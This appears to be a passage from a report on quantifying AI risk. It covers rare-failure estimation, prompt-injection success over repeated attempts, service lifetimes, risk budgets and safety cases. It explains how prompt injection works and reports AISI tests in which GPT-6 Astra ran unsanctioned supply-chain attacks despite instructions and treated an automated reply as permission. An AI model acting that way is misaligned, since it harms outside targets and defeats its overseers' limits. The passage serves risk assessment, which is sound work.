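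| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single-answer test could not distinguish Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B, but in the longer test Llama gave harmful answers to more of the requests. Repeating the single-answer test would not have helped, because a model that always outputs the most likely word gives the same answer every time.

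The last column roughly counts the requests with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, so it is not a failure rate. A request with exactly that chance has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues used another AI model to judge which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, which could inflate the count. Measuring a very rare failure requires a judge that raises false alarms even less often than the failure occurs. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would look unsafe even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

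Taking 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. They take answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails far more often, and then correct for having used the wrong model. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

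weight = chance of this answer from the original model ÷ chance from the unsafe version

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the total number of answers. Suppose that 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that the original model was 5,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to give each of them. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/5,000, and the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

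Angell and colleagues report that this method matches ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison is reliable only for rates that 10,000 answers can measure. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimated rate of 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. Some of the paper's estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and there is nothing to check them against. The method could also miss a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives. It requires access to the model's inner workings, so outside testers usually can't apply it to commercial models.

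The estimates also show that the failure rate for one request is a poor guide to the rate for a reworded version. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For Phi-4, the chance for one request rose from about 1 in a million to 19% in its worst rewording, so a developer who tested only the original would have judged the request safe.

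Failure rates for many rewordings of a request are more informative than the rate for one. Using 30% of the rewordings, Angell and colleagues predicted the chance that at least one of n others would exceed a given elicitation probability. They used the ordinary conversion formula, with queries in place of years, and the predictions were close. But they appear to have divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups. Predicting responses on a new topic would be harder.

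### Repeated attempts by one attacker

The conversion formula treats every query as independent, but an attacker who fails will often try again on the same target. A few developers now report how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's.

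The table compares reported results with those expected if attempts were independent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, a technology news site. The rest come from the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. The three sources describe different tests, so the rows are not a ranking of the models.

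| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Practically 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

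In every row, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest after many attempts. This is probably because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose that attacks on 4 out of 40 targets succeed half the time and attacks on the other 36 never succeed. The average success rate is 5% per attempt, which would give a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. But an attacker who picks one target at random and keeps attacking it has only a 10% chance of success, because that is the chance of picking one of the 4 weak targets.

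In Anthropic's coding test, successful attacks were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and when Opus 5 could reason before acting, 0.56% of all attempts succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, about 27 would have had at least one success, but only 13 did.

Models can rank differently depending on whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario. With an extra safeguard that checks incoming text, attackers succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 and 0.09% against Claude Sonnet 5, but they broke through at least once in four scenarios with Opus 5 and five with Sonnet 5. If one breach gives an attacker everything, the number of breached scenarios is the better guide.

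As with floods, the expected number of successes is the same whether or not attempts are independent. If 1,000 attackers each made 15 attempts against Opus 5 under the conditions of Anthropic's test, about 30 attempts would succeed, and about 20 attackers would succeed at least once. The number of successful attempts can be calculated from the rate per attempt alone, but estimating the number of successful attackers requires a test with repeated attempts, because the conversion formula assumes independence and would overstate it.

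The formula can also underestimate the chance of harm, because the hazard rate rises when an attacker learns from each failure.

A success rate after 15 attempts is a lifetime probability for one attacker, with an exposure window of 15 attempts. Anthropic used to report success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on an earlier benchmark. It retired that benchmark because its models scored too well for the results to distinguish them. Anthropic argues that the replacement, which stops at 15 attempts, is more informative at low numbers of attempts. A limit of 15 may also be realistic if a service blocks persistent attackers. The 2.0% figure is too low for an attacker who can try hundreds of times unnoticed.

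Most developers have not published such figures. VentureBeat compared developers' documents up to May 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score. Meta had a benchmark but no results for repeated attempts, and Google had published no prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic's later comparison provides some of the missing figures for its competitors, though Anthropic was testing its rivals' products. It tested other developers' models as the public can use them, possibly with safeguards, and Claude models without extra safeguards.

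### Test queries and real queries

A failure rate applies to the queries in the test, and real users may send different ones. The rate can also differ greatly between settings, so a result from one may not predict another. According to VentureBeat, attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in one coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen.

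An evaluation can understate or overstate the failure rate in deployment. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because real attackers invent new ones. Its coding test tends to overstate the rate, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. Real attackers seldom know their target so well, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected.

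Yu and colleagues propose a correction for one common difference, which is that tests contain far more harmful requests than real traffic does. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. They suggest multiplying the failure rate in each category by the share of real queries that belong to it:

failures per query = failure rate in the category × share of queries in the category

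The paper illustrates this with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, and a public dataset of about a million chatbot conversations. The results below come from the appendix, because the main text swaps those for the last two categories by mistake.

| Category | Failure rate in the test | Share of real queries | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
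| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The failure rate for sexual content is nine times the rate for self-harm, but the expected number of failures is about 1,000 times as high. The count doesn't measure severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many in the last row. The calculation also treats everything except a clear refusal as a failure and assumes that real queries in each category resemble the test prompts.

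A per-query tolerance is incomplete until the developer specifies which queries it covers. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, a tolerance of one failure per million queries of all kinds allows one attack in 1,000 to succeed. A tolerance of one failure per million attacks is a thousand times stricter.

By the same reasoning, a developer can run fewer tests if only attacks can cause the failure, because it can test attacks alone. By the rule of three, 3,000 attacks without a success would support a limit of one failure in 1,000 attacks. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, that is a limit of one failure in a million queries. Testing ordinary traffic would take three million queries without a failure to support the same limit.

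This saving depends on knowing how common attacks are. If a new attack became popular and attacks rose from one query in 1,000 to one in 100, the same model would produce ten failures per million queries instead of one, even if the new attack worked no better than the old ones. Yu and colleagues recommend treating test results as a lower bound on the real risk and adding a safety margin, as structural engineers do, but don't say how large the margin should be.

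## AI services with no fixed end date

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT on 23 April 2026 and added it to its API the next day, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). Less than five months later, the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT and the coding service Codex on 14 October, according to 财经网's *GPT5.5将于10月14日下线* (2026), a Chinese business news item. The model stayed in the API, where it still had no shutdown date at the start of December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for developers. Anyone who wants to state a lifetime probability for GPT-5.5 has to decide whether its lifetime ends when it leaves ChatGPT and Codex or when it leaves the API, and if they choose the API, they have to guess the date.

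### How long models stay in use

The table shows how long OpenAI offers five of its models, up to the end dates it has announced. The dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, its list of API shutdowns and the sources above. For some models, the period starts on the date in the model's technical name.

| Model | Time in ChatGPT | Time in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 months | 21 months |
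| o3 | 16 months | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 6 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 months | 17 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 months | 7 months by December 2026, no end date |

A model usually leaves ChatGPT first, but The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5 left the API first.

OpenAI promises API users at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three months' notice. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

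A notice period guarantees customers a minimum length of use, but a developer would need a maximum to cap the lifetime probability, and OpenAI doesn't set one. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, it said it generally retires models "two generations back", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. How long a model lasts therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI releases its successors. If OpenAI delayed a new model for safety reasons, the older ones would probably stay in use longer.

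None of this applies to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. OpenAI can stop recommending them but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### The lifetime probability when the end date is unknown

If a service runs for a known period L at a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of at least one harmful event is 1 − e^(−λL). If L is uncertain, the developer can calculate this chance for each possible length of use, multiply it by the probability of that length, and add up the results. In mathematical notation, with E for the average over all possible lengths,

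P = E[1 − e^(−λL)]

Suppose that the hazard rate is 1% a year and the developer plans to run the service for one year. The lifetime probability is then 1.0%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the service proves popular and runs for ten years:

P = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−0.01)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.8% + 1.9% = 2.7%

The ten-year case is unlikely but contributes about 70% of the total. To bring the lifetime probability back down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the hazard rate to about 0.36% a year.

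When λL is small, 1 − e^(−λL) is very nearly λL, so

P ≈ λ × E[L]

The average length of use in the example is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 years, which gives a lifetime probability of 2.8%. For rare events, a developer therefore needs only a good estimate of the average length of use.

Using the service's most likely length, one year, instead of its average, 2.8 years, understates the risk. Uncertainty about the end date doesn't itself raise the risk, since a service certain to run for exactly 2.8 years would have a lifetime probability of 2.76%, slightly more than the 2.70% in the example.

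The four models in the table with a shutdown date will have spent an average of about 18 months in the API. This may underestimate the average for all models because it leaves out those still running without a shutdown date, including any that will last for many years.

A common assumption in reliability work is that the length of use follows an exponential distribution, which means that the service has the same chance of closing in any month, however old it is. If the average length is m years, the rate of closure is 1/m a year. The harmful event and the closure are then in a race, and the chance that the harm comes first is its share of the combined rate:

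P = λ / (λ + 1/m) = λm / (1 + λm)

The integral gives the same answer. The probability density of a length ℓ is (1/m)e^(−ℓ/m), so the average of e^(−λℓ) is 1/(1 + λm), and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the results are as follows:

| Average length of use | Chance of harm, exponential length | Chance of harm, fixed length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.99% | 1.00% |
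| 10 years | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 100 years | 50% | 63% |

For services that last a few years, the shape of the distribution of service lifetimes hardly matters as long as the average is right. A policy of retiring models once they are two generations behind doesn't fit the exponential assumption well, because a new model is much less likely to be retired next month than an old one. But the resulting error in P is tiny compared with the uncertainty about λ.

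### When the average length is infinite

Some distributions of service length have no finite average. Suppose the chance of a service still running after t years is 1/(1 + t). Half of such services close within a year, but one in ten runs for more than nine years and one in a hundred for more than 99. The average length is the area under this curve, which grows without limit as more years are included. The approximation λ × E[L] then gives infinity, which can't be a probability.

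The exact chance is still finite. The developer takes the probability that the first harmful event would arrive at time t, multiplies it by the chance that the service is still running then, and adds up over all times:

P = ∫ λe^(−λt) × 1/(1 + t) dt, from zero to infinity

At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the lifetime probability is 4.1%, about four times the figure for a one-year service, even though the median length of use is one year. Cutting the hazard rate also reduces the lifetime probability less than usual. A tenfold cut, to 0.1% a year, lowers it to 0.63%, a factor of only about 6.4.

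Copies of a downloaded model could in principle run forever. If there is a 20% chance that they do and the hazard rate never falls, the lifetime probability is at least 20% for any rate above zero. Replacing the ten-year case in the earlier example with endless use raises the lifetime probability from 2.7% to 20.8%, and cutting the hazard rate a hundredfold would still leave it just above 20%.

Use of an old model will almost certainly decline as better ones appear, which would lower the hazard rate. The lifetime probability then depends mostly on guesses about how many people will still run the model in 2050 or 2080, much as the average wait for a flood can depend on centuries after the dike has gone. A probability over a stated window, such as the ten years after release, avoids those guesses, but the developer should state that it excludes anything that happens later.

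### Changing hazard rates

All these calculations keep λ constant, which is even less realistic for an AI service than for a river. If λ₁ is the hazard rate in the first year, λ₂ in the second, and so on, then over n years

P = 1 − e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_n))

Growing use is the simplest reason for the hazard rate to change. Suppose one query in 10 billion leads to a catastrophe. A service with 100 million queries in its first year then has a hazard rate of 1% a year. If use doubles every year, the rate rises to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe over five years is 27%, compared with 4.9% if use stays constant. Because the risk per query stays the same, growth does not affect whether the service meets a per-query limit, but it would push the service over a limit of 1% a year in the second year.

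Length of use and hazard rate can also rise together, because popular services tend to last. Suppose a service is equally likely to fail commercially after one year, with an annual hazard rate of 0.5%, or to succeed and run for nine years, with an annual rate of 1.5%. The lifetime probability is 6.6%, but using the average rate of 1% in both cases would give only 4.8%.

New tools create new ways for a model to cause harm. Quartz, a business news site, reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, the faster version of the model, could draw on a user's past chats, uploaded files and Gmail. OpenAI first gave this feature to some paying subscribers and planned to extend it to free and business users within weeks. In September 2026 the company connected three file storage services, Box, Dropbox and SharePoint, to ChatGPT's library, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. Once a model can read email,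 a prompt injection that used to produce a silly answer may expose someone's correspondence. New groups of users can also bring new risks, since teenagers and company accountants ask for different things and suffer different harms from a bad answer.

A provider can also change the model behind a name. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, one of its smaller models, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected more flagged content. Although flagged content isn't necessarily harmful, a test carried out before the update would have been little guide to how the updated model behaved.

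The largest jumps probably come when a new model replaces an old one. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes tests of three OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity exercises. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other programs rely on, and the targets here were outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results:

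| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra's rate is 4.6 times Sol's. There is no good reason to expect the hazard rate of a real service to rise in proportion, for example from 1% a year to 4.6%, because AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

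OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope in OpenAI's own evaluations. The two findings may both be correct, since AISI looked for a kind of behaviour that had already occurred in real incidents, while OpenAI used a wider suite of tests. But a developer updating λ after replacing Sol with Astra could justify a higher or lower figure by choosing the test.

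Capability can change even more abruptly. In December 2026 AISI published test results for three models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

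The two successful models had the same success rate, but a typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model. Because the hazard rate depends on the number of attempts as well as the chance that each succeeds, a table of success rates would not show this difference.

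### Spending a risk budget over time

A developer may cap the total probability of some harm at 1% and divide that 1% among months or years. Banerjee and Raju (2026) work out the conditions for such a division in *CENTRY*, a proposed system for monitoring and regulating AI after release. CENTRY estimates the risk from a system's datasets, hardware and models separately, each with its own limit. If the permitted chances of exceeding each limit at each step add up to at most δ over all T steps, then the chance of any violation during the whole period is at most δ.

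This follows because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances. Unlike the conversion formula for floods, this inequality doesn't require the steps to be independent.

Where there is no reason to treat any step or component differently, Banerjee and Raju suggest an even split:

permitted chance per component per step = δ / (3T)

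If a total probability of 1% over 12 months is split evenly across components and months, each component may have a 0.028% chance of exceeding its limit in each month. If the same total covers 60 months, the monthly figure falls to 0.0056%. The paper describes the even split as easy to implement but not necessarily efficient.

The developer has to know T to calculate these shares. If a service planned for 12 months runs for 60 with the same monthly limits, the total can reach 5%. The developer could restart the guarantee every year, but each restart adds another 1%.

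The guarantee also depends on accurate estimates of the chance of a violation. CENTRY subtracts an allowance for error from each share, so the error can't be larger than the share. For the 60-month service, an estimate could understate the true chance by at most 0.0056 percentage points, and few AI risk estimates are that accurate. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that calibration has to be established for each deployment. They also control the chance that a component's risk, meaning its expected harm, rises above its limit, rather than the chance of harm itself.

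A separate result covers systems that run indefinitely, but its guarantee is weaker. If any excess over the limits tends to shrink by a fraction α at each step, apart from disturbances of average size at most ε, then the long-run average of the excess, measured as a sum of squares, is at most ε/α. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.05. Violations stay small on average but can continue for ever, so the bound suits harms that a developer can repair and is little use for a catastrophe.

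A fixed total over an unlimited time is possible if the yearly allowance falls fast enough. One schedule permits a share of 1/(t(t + 1)) of the budget in year t, which is 1/2 in the first year, 1/6 in the second and 1/12 in the third. Each share can be written as a difference:

1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1)

When we add up the shares, all the terms cancel except the first and last. After n years, the developer has used 1 − 1/(n + 1) of the budget, which approaches the whole budget but never exceeds it. The developer could also halve the allowance every year. The table compares these schedules with an even split for a total budget of 1%.

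| Year | Even split over 5 years | Halving each year | 1/(t(t + 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.125% | 0.083% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.031% | 0.033% |
| 10 | Nothing left | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| All years | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Both falling schedules solve the arithmetic problem by setting much stricter limits for later years. On the last schedule, the tenth year's limit is 55 times stricter than the first year's. If use also doubles every year, the permitted failure rate per query has to fall by a factor of about 28,000 over the same period. A developer who can't reduce failures that quickly has to close the service or exceed the limit.

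Allowing more risk early makes some sense, while the developer is still learning how people use the system. But the schedule gives people who use the service in its first year the least protection, only because they came first. A permanent service with a lifetime limit can't avoid uneven yearly risk, because at any constant hazard rate above zero, the chance of harm approaches 100% as the years go on. A regulator could instead accept a yearly limit, or let the even split run out after five years and require the developer to apply again.

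### A fresh budget for every model

Even a strict lifetime limit can fail if it applies to each model separately. Suppose that every new model gets a budget of 1% for its whole life, and a developer releases five a year. If each model uses its full budget and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of that year's models causes the harm is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

At five models a year, each with a 1% lifetime probability, the combined probability reaches 39% after ten years and 50 models. Five a year isn't an extreme assumption, since OpenAI released seven numbered generations in 2026, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. At 1% each, those seven would have a combined probability of 6.8%.

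Frequent replacement also makes each model look safer. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of harm during the 174 days between GPT-5.5's release and its planned removal from ChatGPT is 0.5%. The risk to users hardly changes, because another model takes over. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. For users, ChatGPT is one service with no end date, so someone who uses it for ten years is exposed to the yearly rate throughout.

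A yearly limit for each model would leave a similar gap, since several models run at once. If a service with a hazard rate of 5% a year divides its users equally among five models that are equally safe per query, each model has a rate of 1% a year and passes a 1% limit, although the rate for the whole service is still 5%. Aviation has the same weakness, because regulators approve one type of aircraft at a time. But an aircraft type can stay in service for decades, while an AI developer can produce a new model in two months.

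One remedy is to set a single risk budget for the whole service and give each replacement model whatever remains. If a service is allowed a 1% risk over five years and its first model has used 0.4% in two, the replacement gets 0.6% for the remaining three. This would also reward a developer for replacing a risky model with a safer one, because the budget would last longer. The amount used is only an estimate, however, and a developer who finds that an old model was more dangerous than expected would have to give its successor a smaller budget.

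Someone would also have to decide when a product is new enough to have its own budget. A chatbot that gains access to email might reasonably count as a new service with new risks, but then a developer could get another 1% budget by adding a feature. A single budget for all of a developer's services would prevent this. It would have to cover models that remain in the API after they are removed from the chatbot, and probably downloaded copies that the developer no longer controls.

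## Thresholds in AI safety cases

A developer that sets a limit on risk still has to convince people such as regulators or its own board that a system stays within it. It can do so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace and car companies have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks.

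In a safety case, arguments support a top claim and evidence supports the arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that evaluates documents. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. The argument is that the system has four layers of protection (policy, testing, controls and monitoring) and is safe if each layer meets its own criteria. The evidence includes a success rate above 95% in tests of fairness and robustness, and confirmation that monitoring detects incidents within 24 hours.

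The threshold determines whether a measured result counts as good enough, as the 95% does here. Anyone can check whether the system passed, but showing that a failure rate of up to 5% in tests is low enough in use takes a further argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an influential proposal, takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is unacceptable. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than some baseline without setting a numerical limit or an allowance for failures.

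### A risk score of 0.18

Lee and colleagues illustrate statistical reasoning with an AI system for process analysis. In their example, an organisation has a risk score threshold of 0.25. The system scores 0.18 based on testing and field data, so the organisation accepts it for deployment.

Neither number has a unit of time or use. If both are probabilities and the hazard rate is constant, the verdict depends on the period that each one covers:

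| Period covered by the 0.18 | Period covered by the 0.25 | System's risk over the threshold's period | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | One year | 18% | Yes |
| One year | Five years | 63% | No |
| Three-month trial | One year | 55% | No |
| Five years | One year | 3.9% | Yes, easily |

The organisation also can't tell how long its approval should last. If the system has an 18% chance of causing harm each year and the 25% limit covers its whole life, it reaches the limit after about 17 months.

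The scores may not be probabilities. If 0.18 is an average of ratings for likelihood and severity, no formula can convert it from one period to another. The example also doesn't specify the harm, and an 18% chance of a misleading report is very different from an 18% chance of a death. This example is only a few lines long and is meant to show a type of reasoning, but a real safety case with the same gaps would be impossible to check.

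The paper's main case study has a clearer unit. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent reviews was 2.8% with the AI reviewer and 3.0% with two humans, against a limit of 5%. A department that handles 1,000 tenders a year would therefore have about 28 inconsistent reviews with AI and 30 without, and the limit would allow 50.

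Even here the threshold is ambiguous. Lee and colleagues define the added risk as the difference between the two rates, which is −0.2 percentage points, but they compare the AI reviewer's rate, 2.8%, with the 5% limit. A 5% limit on the difference would let the AI reviewer be inconsistent in up to 8% of cases. The sample may also be too small. If each tender gives a single yes-or-no result, a rate of 2.8% in 200 cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 5.5%, which is above the limit.

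### Exposure windows in existing proposals

An early framework for AI safety cases, by Clymer and colleagues (2024), specifies a time period. According to Feakins and colleagues, it applies a safety case to a specific "deployment window" and defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Adding a maximum probability to this window and definition would make a complete risk threshold.

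Feakins and colleagues object to focusing on the decision to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash, and that a safety case should cover a system from the start of development until it goes out of use. This is a good reason to look for evidence beyond the final tests, but a developer can maintain one safety case for a system's whole life and still limit each numerical claim in it to the next 12 months.

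Researchers at the UK's AISI have also published several proposals. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help developers show decision-makers that their systems are safe, and can support the commitments companies made in Seoul. They leave open what the top claim should be. They also consider separate safety cases for different stages, such as pretraining, the long first stage of training. Feakins and colleagues think this splits up decisions that affect one another.

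One AISI template on cyberattacks includes the claim that a system "poses no risk" of a novel attack. Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for supporting this claim with evidence but no argument in between. The claim also implies a probability of zero, which no number of tests can establish. Their own example has a similar problem. Its top claim is that an AI system does not lead to a catastrophic impact, and much of the evidence is a placeholder for a percentage improvement, such as "an X% decrease" in harmful answers about weapons compared with earlier models. Without the starting rate, such a percentage doesn't show how much risk remains.

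OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 29 September 2026, covers only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitting that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal includes containment, live monitoring and records that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report, adds that several senior managers would review each case and any of them could veto the training run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

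These rules determine who decides and when to stop, but they don't set a maximum probability of escape. A training run would be an easy place to start with such a limit. Unlike a public chatbot, it has a beginning and an end, so a developer could state the probability of an escape over the whole run without guessing how long the system will be in use.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. These reviews give each stage a clear starting point, but a model might spend a week or a year in a stage, and the risk would grow with time.

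OpenAI has also proposed thresholds that depend on capability instead of time. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. One suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A developer could use such a threshold to determine when a stronger model needs a new safety case, but not how long an existing model's safety case remains valid.

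### Probability and confidence

In the claim "we are 95% confident that the chance of a leak this year is at most 1%", the 1% is an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the 95% is the assessor's confidence in that limit. More testing can raise the confidence without making the system safer, and a new safeguard can make a leak less likely before anyone has evidence that it works.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that confidence needs its own formal treatment because experts can rarely be certain of a claim about safety. A simple calculation shows how much it can matter. There is a 5% chance that the claim about the leak is wrong. If a leak is then certain, the overall chance of a leak is

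0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

Most of this total comes from the assessor's doubt, and it would still be 5% if the claimed probability were zero. The assumption that a leak is certain if the claim is wrong is very pessimistic. If the chance of a leak in that case were 10%, the total would be only 1.45%. A regulator that sets a limit of 1% has to specify whether the limit applies to the claimed probability or to the total. Under the pessimistic assumption, the total would be below 1% if the assessor were 99.5% confident in a probability of 0.5%.

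This doubt is reasonable even after a thorough assessment. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly such assessments can go wrong. Strigini (2023) suggests in a workshop talk that people may accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents, but are uneasy that the probability is itself uncertain. He also wonders whether keeping the probability separate from the uncertainty about it might protect the process from some kinds of corruption. This is plausible, because a company that reported only the total could offset weak evidence with an optimistic estimate of the risk. It would be safer to report the probability and the confidence separately, and the total as well if a decision depends on it.

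The confidence level of a test is also different from an assessor's confidence in a system. Suppose that 100 models take a test that a model exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time. Ten of the models never fail, and the other 90 are just above the limit. The ten all pass, along with four or five of the others, so nearly a third of the models that pass are over the limit. To know how much to trust a pass, the assessor needs some idea, before the test, of how good the models are likely to be.

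### Inferring future safety from past operation

Tests before release are usually far too short to support a claim about a system's whole life. In a talk on self-driving cars, Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a company would need 275 million miles of test driving without a fatality to be 95% confident that the fatality rate is below about one per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving. Strigini concludes that assessors also need to use what they knew before the cars went on the road.

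Aviation has the same difficulty. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), an aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, but only about 1,000 test flights before certification. The paper argues that regulators initially need only enough confidence for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports a claim about the next six months, with a larger fleet.

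Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, develop this idea into a method for introducing a new type of system. The method keeps the early risk of accidents acceptable by limiting the scale of use at first, then expanding use as evidence of safe operation accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that the method gives a minimum probability of operating without failure over a limited future period, called the "confidence horizon".

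A simplified example shows how the reasoning works. From the quality of the design and the checks on it, an assessor is 90% confident that an aircraft's software has no dangerous fault. Out of 1,000 such programs, 900 would therefore have no fault and 100 would have one. Each program then completes 1,000 test flights, and any that fail are rejected. The assessor doesn't know how often faulty software fails, so the table compares three rates:

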